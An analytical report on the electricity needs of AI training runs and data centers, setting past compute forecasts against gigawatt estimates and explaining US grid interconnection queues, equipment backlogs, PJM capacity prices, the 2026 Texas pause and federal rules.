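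The claim still spread widely. Bryce, writing in the magazine *Interactive Week*, reported that George W. Bush had repeated the 8% figure at a campaign stop in Michigan. The *Forbes* article gave the forecast ten years, but IEEE Spectrum's *Fueling the Internet* reported that Huber and Mills expected the internet to take 30–50% of US power demand in 20 years. The later date is probably the source of the version people now remember, that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020.

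Neither date was close to right. Data centers used about 2% of US electricity by 2010, according to a presentation for a 2026 conference of NASEO, an association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out PCs, but adding any reasonable estimate for them would not bring the total near half. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, blames such claims for hundreds of unneeded power plants that cost their investors dearly. He has argued for energy efficiency for decades and so has an interest in this account, but he and the other critics were right about the numbers.

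National demand then stayed nearly flat from the mid-2000s into the early 2020s, as more efficient lights, appliances and computers offset growth elsewhere. It fell in 2023 and rose 2% in 2024, which Lovins says was the fourth-fastest rate in a decade. Data centers' share rose from 4.4% to 4.5% in 2024. A forecaster would see no sign of a shortage in these totals.

Researchers who had been right in 1999 were still warning against exaggeration. *The Internet Eats Up Less Energy Than You Might Think* (Lohr, 2021) reported a new analysis by Koomey and Eric Masanet, who concluded that people had overstated the environmental harm done by data centers and even by Bitcoin. They were writing about total energy use and its effect on the environment, a subject on which they had a strong record.

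The 1999 episode is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because Huber and Mills went wrong mainly by overstating how much electricity computers were already using. The power needed for a training run is much easier to work out, since it depends on the number of chips and their rated power, and developers have published both for many models. National totals can also hide what happens locally. Lovins notes that data centers reportedly used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. A developer connects to a particular grid, so flat demand elsewhere doesn't help much.

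### The people who did warn

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, is the best-known early warning about AI's demand for compute. They collected 1,058 research papers and measured how performance had improved with compute in five areas, including image recognition, translation and question answering. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compute had grown with roughly the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from the seventh power to about the fourteenth. Halving the error rate therefore took around 500 times (2⁹) as much compute, though in theory it might take as little as 16 times. The researchers estimated that three years of algorithmic progress was worth only a tenfold increase in compute.

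Thompson and colleagues were mainly concerned about money. For decades, chips had improved quickly enough to keep the cost of the largest neural networks roughly stable. After 2012, developers got most of their extra compute by running more chips for longer, so costs rose about as fast as compute did. The paper concluded that progress along these lines was becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", but the environmental concern was emissions, not a shortage of electricity. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to train models with less compute, also raises the problem of cost, putting the price of continued progress in several fields at "billions to trillions" of dollars.

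The same arithmetic applies to power. Without better chips or longer runs, 500 times as much compute needs 500 times the power, which would turn a 2 MW run into a 1 GW run. Cost didn't stop developers, who turned out to be willing to pay far more than they had in 2020. Their spending made power a more pressing question, because every extra dollar spent on chips increased the demand for electricity.

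In *Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators*, Shankar and Reuther (2022) compared the energy per operation of AI chips introduced between 2012 and 2022. The least efficient chip used about 27 times as much energy as the most efficient for 16-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as much for 32-bit arithmetic. Doubling efficiency every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, would have produced a 32-fold gain over the decade. Complete systems were less efficient than the chips inside them because memory and networking also use energy.

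Shankar and Reuther correctly warned that growth in training would more than cancel these gains. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises about a millionfold in a decade, so even with a 27-fold gain in efficiency, the largest run would use nearly 40,000 times as much electricity. The researchers wanted engineers to treat energy as a design variable, alongside hardware and algorithms. They were concerned with efficiency and sustainability, and did not ask whether utilities could supply the power.

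The chip industry came closer to that question. In a summary of its ten-year research plan, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) warned that rising energy demand for computing, set against global energy production, was "creating new risk". This warning was about how much energy would be available, but it compared all computing with the whole world's energy output and did not address when one company could connect one site. In response, the industry asked for $750 million a year for research into new kinds of computing that would be more than a million times as energy-efficient. According to eeNews Europe's *Sustainability key to semiconductor roadmap for the chiplet era*, the full plan came out in January 2021, and the roadmap that followed it made energy efficiency one of its main considerations. At a webinar about the plan that March, an audience member called AI "very energy intensive"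 and complained that people were using it indiscriminately (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021).

In a 2024 appendix, Cottier and colleagues extended their power trend forward from Gemini Ultra's 35 MW and projected that the largest training run would draw 1 GW in 2028. Their range for the growth rate, 1.9-fold to 2.6-fold a year, puts the date between mid-2027 and early 2029. They cautioned that although they had found electricity to be a small share of the cost, regulation and logistics might hold up power supplies in the coming years, and they left the question to later work. The trend goes back years before 2024, and anyone who had extended it in 2020, when the largest runs needed only a few megawatts, would have reached a gigawatt before the end of the decade.

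## Turning an amount of compute into gigawatts

Each of the older forecasts produced an amount of compute for a given year. One formula is enough to work out how much electricity that compute would have needed:

*power = compute ÷ (achieved FLOP per joule × length of the run in seconds)*

Dividing the compute by FLOP per joule gives the energy in joules, and dividing that by the number of seconds gives joules per second, or watts. The efficiency figure has to describe what the whole site achieves. A chip's data sheet lists its top speed and its own power draw, but a chip in a real training run spends much of its time waiting for data, and the site also has to power ordinary processors, network switches and cooling. The efficiency term therefore has three parts:

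*achieved FLOP per joule = peak FLOP/s of a chip × fraction of the peak achieved ÷ site watts per chip*

### The Llama run, worked through

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI calculated the power by counting chips: 16,000 H100s at 1,700 W each come to 27 MW. The formula starts from the compute and the time. Meta used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, so the cluster averaged about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and each chip about 4 × 10¹⁴. That is 40% of the H100's peak of 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic. At 1,700 W per chip, the site got about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP from each joule, so the power was

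4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2.4 × 10¹¹ × 6.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 27 million watts.

The two answers had to agree, because the 40% comes from the same run. It can, however, be compared with other estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40% for the largest training runs in general. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, gives 30–40% as typical and 90 days as the length of the Llama run. A run of that length would still draw 27 MW, since the number of chips is the same, but the fraction achieved would be 32% and the FLOP per joule would be a fifth lower. Errors of that size affect every figure below.

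The 27 MW is the capacity Meta had to have available. The average draw during training is lower, typically about three-quarters of the peak according to Epoch AI. For Llama, that would be about 20 MW.

### Where the watts go

An H100 is rated at 700 W, and the rest of the 1,700 W goes to the equipment around it. Epoch AI's more recent breakdown, for Nvidia's GB200 systems, multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 to include the other parts of the servers, by 1.14 for the network and management machines, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The product is 2.44, so Epoch AI concludes that the AI chips (GPUs) take about 40% of a site's power at peak. The other parts of the servers take about 22%, the network and management machines 9%, and cooling, lighting and losses 29%.

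The factor of 1.4 is higher than the 1.2 usually quoted for AI data centers because it applies to a site at maximum load, while 1.2 is an average over a year. A developer requesting a grid connection needs the higher factor.

These shares limit the gains from better buildings. A site that used power only for its AI chips would be 2.4 times as efficient as a real one. Chip makers achieve a gain of that size in about three years.

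### How fast each term changes

Estimates of how fast chips become more energy-efficient depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that peak FLOP/s per watt grew 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. EPRI cites a similar 26% a year from a set of more than 47 chips, and 40% a year for nine widely used AI chips, though with so few chips the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Nvidia's B200, which succeeded the H100 after about two years, is 62% more efficient, or 27% a year. Over six years, growth of 28% a year multiplies efficiency by 4.4, and growth of 40% a year multiplies it by 7.5.

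*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the energy efficiency of whole sites improved 1.34x a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25x to 1.43x. The estimate uses 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened, and measures efficiency as peak speed divided by power requirement. Almost all of the gain came from new chips, and improvements in cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year.

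Both the 1.28x and the 1.34x leave out most of the gain from *number precision*, the number of bits a chip uses to store each value. A chip handles shorter numbers faster for the same power. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so switching should halve the energy per FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to switch by 2030, and according to EPRI some, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, already had in part. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling, because less precise numbers can make training less effective. The gain would also come only once, unless developers later learn to train with 4-bit numbers.

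The last term is the length of the run. A longer run needs less power for the same compute. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by 20% a year since 2010, and EPRI puts the increase at 26% a year for notable models and about 50% for the largest ones since 2018. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. EPRI expects growth to slow to 10–20% a year because developers want to release models before their competitors do. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a run that lasts more than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day.

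Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient between the Llama run and 2030. It also expected a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of 3 from longer runs. Multiplied together, these gains would let each watt of capacity support 24 times as much training compute. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030 is 5,000 times Llama's compute, so it would require about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

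The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, and EPRI warns that they may not be. If chips improve faster than expected, a developer might train a larger model instead of using less power, and if runs can't get any longer, it might accept less compute instead of building a larger cluster. The formula still holds in both cases, but a forecaster who changes one factor can't assume that the others will stay the same.

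### The power implied by Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 inputs give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025. That is close to the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, which was released that year and is the largest known run to date, according to Epoch AI.

Some of that accuracy was luck. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra had expected a developer to spend about twice as much but get only about 40% as many FLOP per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The Grok 4 figures are rough, since Epoch AI had to rely on vague public statements from xAI.

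Cotra's 2022 correction to the price of compute made her forecast for 2025 less accurate. At the corrected price, $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which 100,000 chips would complete in about 100 days. At 1,700 W per chip, the site would need 170 MW. EPRI puts the site's capacity at around 150 MW when it held 100,000 chips, but does not know how many were running when xAI trained Grok 4. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the same efficiency and length would need about 140 MW. With the corrected price, the forecast run would need about 1.3 GW, more than four times the capacity of the largest AI supercomputer operating in March 2025. The corrected forecast did run into a power limit, because it expected compute to be far cheaper than it turned out to be.

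If spending doubles every two years, Cotra's 2020 inputs give 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2030, about 226 times Llama's compute. Dividing by Epoch AI's factor of 24 gives a power requirement 9.4 times Llama's, or about 250 MW. If runs stayed at 72 days, the requirement would be about 760 MW. If developers also kept to 16-bit arithmetic, it would be 1.5 GW, within the 1 to 5 GW that Epoch AI thought a single campus could have by 2030.

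For years after 2030, the table assumes that chip efficiency keeps improving by 1.28x a year and that number precision and run length stay at their 2030 values.

| Year | Largest run on Cotra's 2020 inputs | Power if runs last 7 months | Power if runs last 72 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.25 GW | 0.8 GW |
| 2035 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.7 GW | 5 GW |
| 2038 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 5 GW | 16 GW |
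| 2040 | 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 11 GW | 33 GW |

If runs last seven months, as Epoch AI's tripling implies, the largest run reaches 5 GW around 2038. Using the site-wide 1.34x instead of 1.28x moves the date to 2039, and letting spending double every 2.5 years moves it to about 2041. If runs stay at 72 days, the date moves up to 2035. The late 2030s is therefore a reasonable reading of the forecast, though the date depends more on run length than on any other assumption.

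Power grows slowly in Cotra's forecast because she expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years, or 1.32x a year, which is about as fast as FLOP per joule improves. If both improve at the same rate, each dollar spent on training always buys about the same number of watts, so power grows only as fast as spending, which doubles every two years in her forecast. The power used by the largest training runs has grown faster than that, at 2.2x a year according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power for a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

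The inputs from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament imply much less compute, about 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2030. With Epoch AI's factor of 24, that run would need about 3 MW, roughly a ninth of what Meta used for a training run in 2024.

### Davidson's chips, counted in watts

Davidson assumed that the number of chips would grow 22% a year once investors recognized how much AI was worth. Converting that to power also requires knowing how the power draw per chip changes. In leading AI supercomputers, the speed of each chip grew 1.6x a year while efficiency grew 1.34x, so power per chip grew about 1.2x a year. The power ratings of Nvidia's chips rose at about the same rate, from 700 W for the H100 to 1,000 W for the B200 two years later. Under Davidson's assumption, AI power would therefore grow 22% a year if the wattage per chip stayed the same, and about 46% a year if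 it kept rising at that rate.

Actual growth was faster. A projection in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, puts the power capacity of AI data centers at about 21 GW in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level. At Davidson's rates, power would have risen by half over those two years (at 22% a year) or doubled (at 46%). EPRI estimates slower recent growth, 64% a year, by dividing the 2.3x annual growth in computing power from installed Nvidia chips by efficiency gains of 1.4x. This is still well above both of Davidson's rates.

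The gap exists partly because Davidson's 22% partly reflects the revenue growth of TSMC, which makes chips for phones and many other products besides AI. Makers of AI chips could expand much faster by taking capacity from those products. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that two million H100s, about a year's output at the time, would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the production process that makes them. As long as AI uses a small share of a factory's output, the growth rate of the whole industry is a poor guide to how fast AI chip production can grow. Davidson's model does allow for a rising share, but in the size of the largest training run.

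AI data centers had about 5 GW in 2023, according to the ITU figures. Growth of 22% a year would bring them to about 20 GW in 2030, less than the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. Growth of 46% a year would bring them to about 70 GW, less than the 100 GW or more of AI capacity that EPRI projects worldwide for 2030.

So Cotra's original forecast and Davidson's chip growth both stayed below any plausible power limit in the 2020s, because Cotra expected spending to grow slowly and Davidson expected chips to multiply slowly. Neither projection needed a power term for that decade, except with Cotra's corrected price of compute or in a very fast takeoff. If one developer used a quarter of Davidson's 70 GW for a single training run, it would need about 18 GW. Epoch AI thought that power plants and grids in one location were unlikely to supply more than 10 GW, so the developer would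 have to train the model across several regions.

### What one training run leaves out

Calculating the power for a training run leaves out the rest of a developer's work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power use divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. Several developers also train large models at the same time. The 170 MW for Grok 4 was less than 1% of the 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025. A forecast could therefore be right about the largest run without indicating how many gigawatts the industry would be competing for.

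Cotra allowed for part of this by assuming that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run. Applying the tenfold figure to power raises the 140 MW for her 2025 run to 1.4 GW for one developer. That could be a serious problem for a local utility, even though the run alone uses no more power than many industrial sites. The demand also continues after the run ends, because developers who have spent billions of dollars on chips immediately use them for other work.

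A developer who cannot get more power can still train a larger model by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users, at least until those uses become too valuable to cut. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. When Epoch AI projected the largest run of 2030, it assumed that one company would hold about a third of AI power capacity and use 80% of that for training, so a single run would get about 26% of the total. Grok 4 used about 3% of the 5 GW that EPRI estimated for AI in the United States in 2025. Power shortages would therefore probably slow AI work as a whole before they limited the largest run.

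Inference is also harder to forecast from FLOP alone, because software changes how much useful work a chip does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the chips' compute capacity grew 2.6x. A forecaster who converted only the compute into power would get the gigawatts right but underestimate what users got from them.

In Davidson's model, inference would need the most power. The ten billion AI systems in one of his milestones would need ten billion H100s. At 1,700 W each, they would draw 17,000 GW, about 36 times the average power generated in the United States. If the energy efficiency of sites kept improving by 1.34x a year, the power needed would fall to the current US average in about 12 years. The software progress that Davidson expected would shorten that time. Without it, ten billion systems would reach a power limit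 long before any single training run on Cotra's path did.

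## How a data center is connected to the grid, and why it takes years

Developers can build a data center faster than utilities can extend the grid to it. In 2025 the IEA estimated that a data center can be running two to three years after work starts, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years. This gap has caused much of the trouble AI developers have had with electricity since 2024.

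### From request to first power

A developer planning a 300 MW campus deals directly with a utility, which owns the local lines and substations, and indirectly with a grid operator, which runs the regional network and keeps supply equal to demand from second to second. In most of Texas, the grid operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

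The developer applies to the utility, stating how much power it wants, where, and how quickly its demand will rise. It then joins the *large-load queue*, the list of big users waiting for a connection. ERCOT puts sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more on this list.

Engineers next study how the new load would affect the network. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) lists three analyses. A steady-state analysis checks whether any line or transformer would overload, usually including cases where other equipment has failed. A short-circuit analysis checks that the protective equipment can still cut off a fault. A stability analysis checks that the grid settles down after a sudden disturbance, which matters for data centers because many of them can drop off the grid at once. PJM proposed rules on this in November 2026, after an incident in its region that July.

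The studies take a long time partly because they depend on each other. If a line has 400 MW to spare, the 300 MW campus fits, but a 200 MW site that applies later does not, so the utility plans an upgrade for it. If the campus then drops out, the second site no longer needs the upgrade and its study is out of date. ERCOT (2026) found that each new large project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which led to costly restudies and delays.

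In response, ERCOT decided to study all the eligible projects together and divide the available capacity among them. Developers in the first group, called Batch Zero, had to submit their documents by July 10, 2026. ERCOT planned to tell each one in spring 2027 how many megawatts it could have, and to publish the final transmission plan in fall 2027, about 15 months after the application deadline. It set this schedule before the state halted the process in August. ERCOT allocates capacity separately for each of the first six years, so the 300 MW campus might get 100 MW in the first year and the rest in the fourth. Once it receives its allocation, the developer has 30 days to sign an agreement.

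The agreement settles who pays. The developer normally pays for equipment that serves only the campus, such as its substation and the short line to it. The dispute is over upgrades to the shared network, which utilities have traditionally charged to all their customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes a proposal to limit that sharing from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in a group of central states. All customers in the region would pay for upgrades up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the new user would pay the rest over as long as 40 years. For any site above 50 MW, the limit would be $25 million. If the 300 MW campus needed $100 million of upgrades, its developer would pay $75 million.

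That is small compared with the cost of the campus itself, which would be about $9 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. But the developer can't get a line finished much sooner by spending more, because the utility still has to choose a route, get permits, buy land rights and often face opponents in court.

While crews build, the utility waits for equipment. Then it energizes the site, usually in stages as the developer installs servers. In Texas, ERCOT must also approve this step.

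The steps before the agreement mostly follow one another, while those after it overlap. A rough formula is

*time to first power = study and agreement + the slowest of (equipment, lines, buildings)*

If the first term is 15 months and a new substation transformer takes two and a half years, a site that needs only the transformer would wait about four years. A site that needs a new transmission line would wait five to nine years. A site beside a strong substation with spare capacity could get power much sooner, so developers look hard for such sites.

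### Transformers and turbines

A large power transformer converts electricity from the transmission network's voltage to the voltage a site uses. Manufacturers build most of them to order, in a small number of factories, with special steel and a lot of skilled handwork. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that in mid-2025 the average wait was 128 weeks, about two and a half years, for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Before the pandemic, buyers commonly waited about a year.

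If a utility waits for the developer to sign before ordering a transformer, the whole delivery time is added to the schedule, but if it orders earlier, it may end up with equipment that nobody needs. During ERCOT's consultation, Monarch Energy asked ERCOT to treat money already committed to equipment with long delivery times as equivalent to a signed agreement.

Data centers add to the demand for power, and the gas turbines to generate it can take years to get. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW, and planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years. Some buyers in 2025 reported being quoted waits of up to seven years.

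### The queue for power plants

Power plants wait in a separate line, the *generator interconnection queue*. The studies are similar, but they check whether the network can carry the plant's output away. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of generation and storage in the US queues at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of all existing American power plants, though most applicants never build anything. The typical plant that opened in 2023 had applied about five years earlier, compared with under two years for plants that opened in 2008.

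A data center can therefore have its substation ready and still face a power shortage, because the plants that would supply it are still waiting in the queue for generators. Adding demand in a region without new power plants uses up the reserve that the grid operator keeps for heat waves and breakdowns. Eventually the operator must refuse new users, cut them off when supply is short, or accept a higher risk of blackouts.

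Faster studies would remove only part of the delay. In July 2025 PJM (2025) reported that more than 46 GW of generation it had approved was still unbuilt, and it blamed permits, supply chains and changing project economics. This unbuilt capacity exceeds PJM's entire forecast growth in peak demand to 2030. The developers were waiting for things other than grid approval, such as turbines, transformers or a buyer.

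### What a power purchase agreement does

When technology companies announce that they have bought gigawatts of electricity, they have usually signed a *power purchase agreement*, a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output at agreed terms. Many of these contracts are purely financial. For example, a company might agree on $60 per megawatt-hour with a solar farm, which sells its power into the regional market. When the market price is $40, the company pays the farm the $20 difference, and when it is $75, the farm pays the company $15. This gives the farm a steady income and the company a predictable price, but the company's data center still draws from the same grid as before.

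The contract doesn't move the data center up the large-load queue or add a transformer at its substation. If the plant already exists, the contract adds no power to the region. If the plant is new, the steady income helps its owner borrow the money to build it, but the plant still has to get through the generator queue and the equipment backlog. A contract signed in 2026 with a plant that opens in 2031 adds no power in time for a data center scheduled to open in 2028.

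Such contracts can still help the region later. In June 2026 PJM began matching large users with companies that would build new generation for them, under contracts that often run for ten years or more. ISO New England's proposed rules would require large users that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply, so a contract with a new plant could become part of getting connected. A plant on the data center's own site, by contrast, can deliver power without waiting for the wider grid.

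### Northern Virginia and the price of capacity in PJM

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and transmission capacity limited their growth before money or chips did. In July 2022 the local utility, Dominion, warned developers in eastern Loudoun County that it might not be able to supply new sites in full until 2026 because it first had to build new transmission lines. By 2024 it was telling developers of sites above 100 MW that they might wait up to seven years for a connection. At the end of that year it had about 40 GW of data center requests at some stage of contract, but developers had signed final service agreements for only about 9 GW of that.

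The problem then spread from the wires to the power plants. PJM runs auctions in which it pays plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year, when demand peaks. It pays for each megawatt per day, on top of whatever the plants earn by selling electricity. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices, which PJM and others complete with the totals:

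| Delivery year, from June | Price per MW-day | Total value | Shortfall against PJM's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 6,831 MW |

The ninefold jump came in the July 2024 auction. The last three prices are all at a cap that federal regulators approved, so they understate the shortage. In Dominion's zone, the price had already reached $444.26 for 2025/26, according to PJM's *2026/2027 BRA Report*, and the cap then lowered it to $329.17 while the price in most of the region rose. The most recent auctions were the first in which the whole region fell short of PJM's standard, which aims for no more than one shortage in ten years. The shortfall would leave PJM with thinner reserves in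 2028, but it doesn't mean there will be blackouts.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, blamed data centers for much of the increase. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the firm attributed to them $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. The estimate covers both existing data centers and those in PJM's forecast, whether or not they are used for AI. If some of the forecast sites never open, customers will have paid to reserve power for them.

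The higher capacity price is unlikely to deter AI developers, because electricity is a small part of their costs. At $325 per megawatt-day, a site that draws 1 GW at the peak pays about $119 million a year for capacity, up from $11 million at the 2024/25 price. Households also pay more, because they compete with the site for the same power plants.

The higher price hasn't brought many new plants yet, either. PJM (2026) reported that the July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants. Total cleared supply rose by 3.7 GW, but mostly because PJM rated gas plants as more dependable, some coal plants switched to gas, and some plants that had stayed out of the previous auction came back. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, or more than 5 GW a year, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the total. According to the New Jersey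 investigation, investors are also reluctant to build because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its market rules. Uncertainty about the large-load queue can therefore delay the generators needed by the data centers that do get built.

### Why 474 GW in Texas is not 474 GW of demand

Texas has cheap land, gas and wind, and a reputation for connecting large users quickly. By August 2026 its large-load queue held requests from more than 1,800 projects for over 474 GW, with data centers making up about 90% of the total, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The state's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. The requests were close to the combined average output of all U.S. power plants, and four times the capacity of all the world's data centers by the IEA's count. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the data centers alone would cost about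 $13 trillion.

A queue gets this long because joining costs little relative to what a place might be worth. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus may apply at four sites to see which utility can serve it first. Two rival developers who hope to rent space to the same AI company may each apply at four sites too. The utilities then have 12 requests totaling 6 GW for a single 0.5 GW campus. Some applicants have land but no customer or financing, and plan to sell the site once it has a grid connection. Even serious applicants tend to request more power than they will use, since asking for more later would mean starting the process again.

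The inflated total also delays real projects, because engineers have to study requests from sites that will never be built and plan lines for them. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reported that ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had peak demand reaching about 368 GW, roughly four times the record. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he expected less growth than that. In June the chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, Thomas Gleeson, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

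Planners can correct such a total by multiplying it by a *realization rate*, the fraction of past requests that turned into real demand on time. ERCOT considered this but decided to count only the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. A past realization rate would be unreliable, since hardly any sites of this size existed a few years ago. Counting only qualified projects is slower, but planners then know where to build lines.

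Texas lawmakers had meanwhile made it harder to hold a place in the queue by passing Senate Bill 6 in 2025. Its main terms require applicants to prove control of the site, pay for most of the upgrades they need, accept disconnection in an emergency and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state (Kern 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

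ERCOT first sorted the projects in its queue in September 2026. It placed 204 projects, totaling 66.4 GW, in the most advanced category and would mostly preserve their earlier allocations. Another 158 projects, totaling 127.9 GW, would share whatever capacity the group study found. ERCOT excluded the remaining 373 projects, totaling 302.2 GW, from the batch. The three groups add up to 496 GW, somewhat more than the August total, but contain far fewer than 1,800 projects, so the two counts evidently cover different things. Even the 66.4 GW in the most advanced category is more than half the capacity of all the world's data centers, so it probably still includes many projects that won't be built.

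### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit data centers that wanted to connect to the grid. In response, ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. The halt on approvals affected sites at the end of the process, some of which may already have been built. ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for classifying projects and issued conditional classifications on September 3.

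ERCOT then surveyed 461 data centers about their power, water, finances, ownership and effect on their neighbors. It also asked Batch Zero applicants for evidence such as permits and a deed or lease. On September 21 Abbott also paused environmental permits, which data centers need for equipment such as gas generators.

The permit pause ended on November 16, after the governor's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. The grid pause was a separate order, and as of November 28 ERCOT had published no notice ending it, so a developer could get permission to build but not to connect to the grid. Some news reports took the end of the permit pause to mean that Texas had lifted its freeze.

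By December 3, 95% of the projects had answered the audit's survey, but only six had said they would let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the commission on December 17. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium on data centers once she took office in January 2027, and legislators had filed several bills to restrict them.

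The commission's staff were also drafting a standard contract for large users. Under their November draft, the user would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it and make nonrefundable payments toward related transmission equipment. Its minimum bill would depend on the peak demand it had contracted for, so a developer who contracted for 500 MW and used 200 MW would pay for some of the difference. ERCOT could also give unused capacity to other users in some circumstances. These terms would make it expensive to reserve more capacity than a project needs, which may do more to shorten the queue than the audit.

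### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and transmission between states, while the states regulate retail service to customers, including most data centers. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas. In October 2025 the Trump administration asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large users. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered each of six regional grid operators to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that this fell short of what the administration wanted. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reported that FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

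The orders covered the application and study process, protecting other customers from the cost of upgrades, sites located at power plants, flexible service for users who can cut their demand, and joint studies of loads and the generators that would serve them.

The dispute over PJM shows how hard it is to divide authority between federal and state regulators. PJM wanted new large users either to supply matching generation or to have their power cut first in an emergency. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*), but it let PJM keep a registry of large users. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators have to make that rule (Fox 32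 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

On November 16, PJM filed a proposal to study large loads and new generators together in a single 12-month cycle, which it says should be twice as fast as the current process. Combining them makes sense because a new plant next to a new data center may remove the need for an upgrade that either would need alone. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027. The first applicants would therefore get their study results around the end of 2028, and would still have to wait for equipment and construction.

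PJM also proposed services that would let a site connect earlier if it agreed to cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. After one failure the site would lose the service for 120 days, and after a second it would lose it altogether. SPP proposed a service that would cut a user to zero whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour. The idea is that a line or a fleet of power plants is full for only some hours of the year, so a user who can stop during those hours needs no upgrade. The drawback for a developer is that thousands of expensive chips would stand idle during the cuts.

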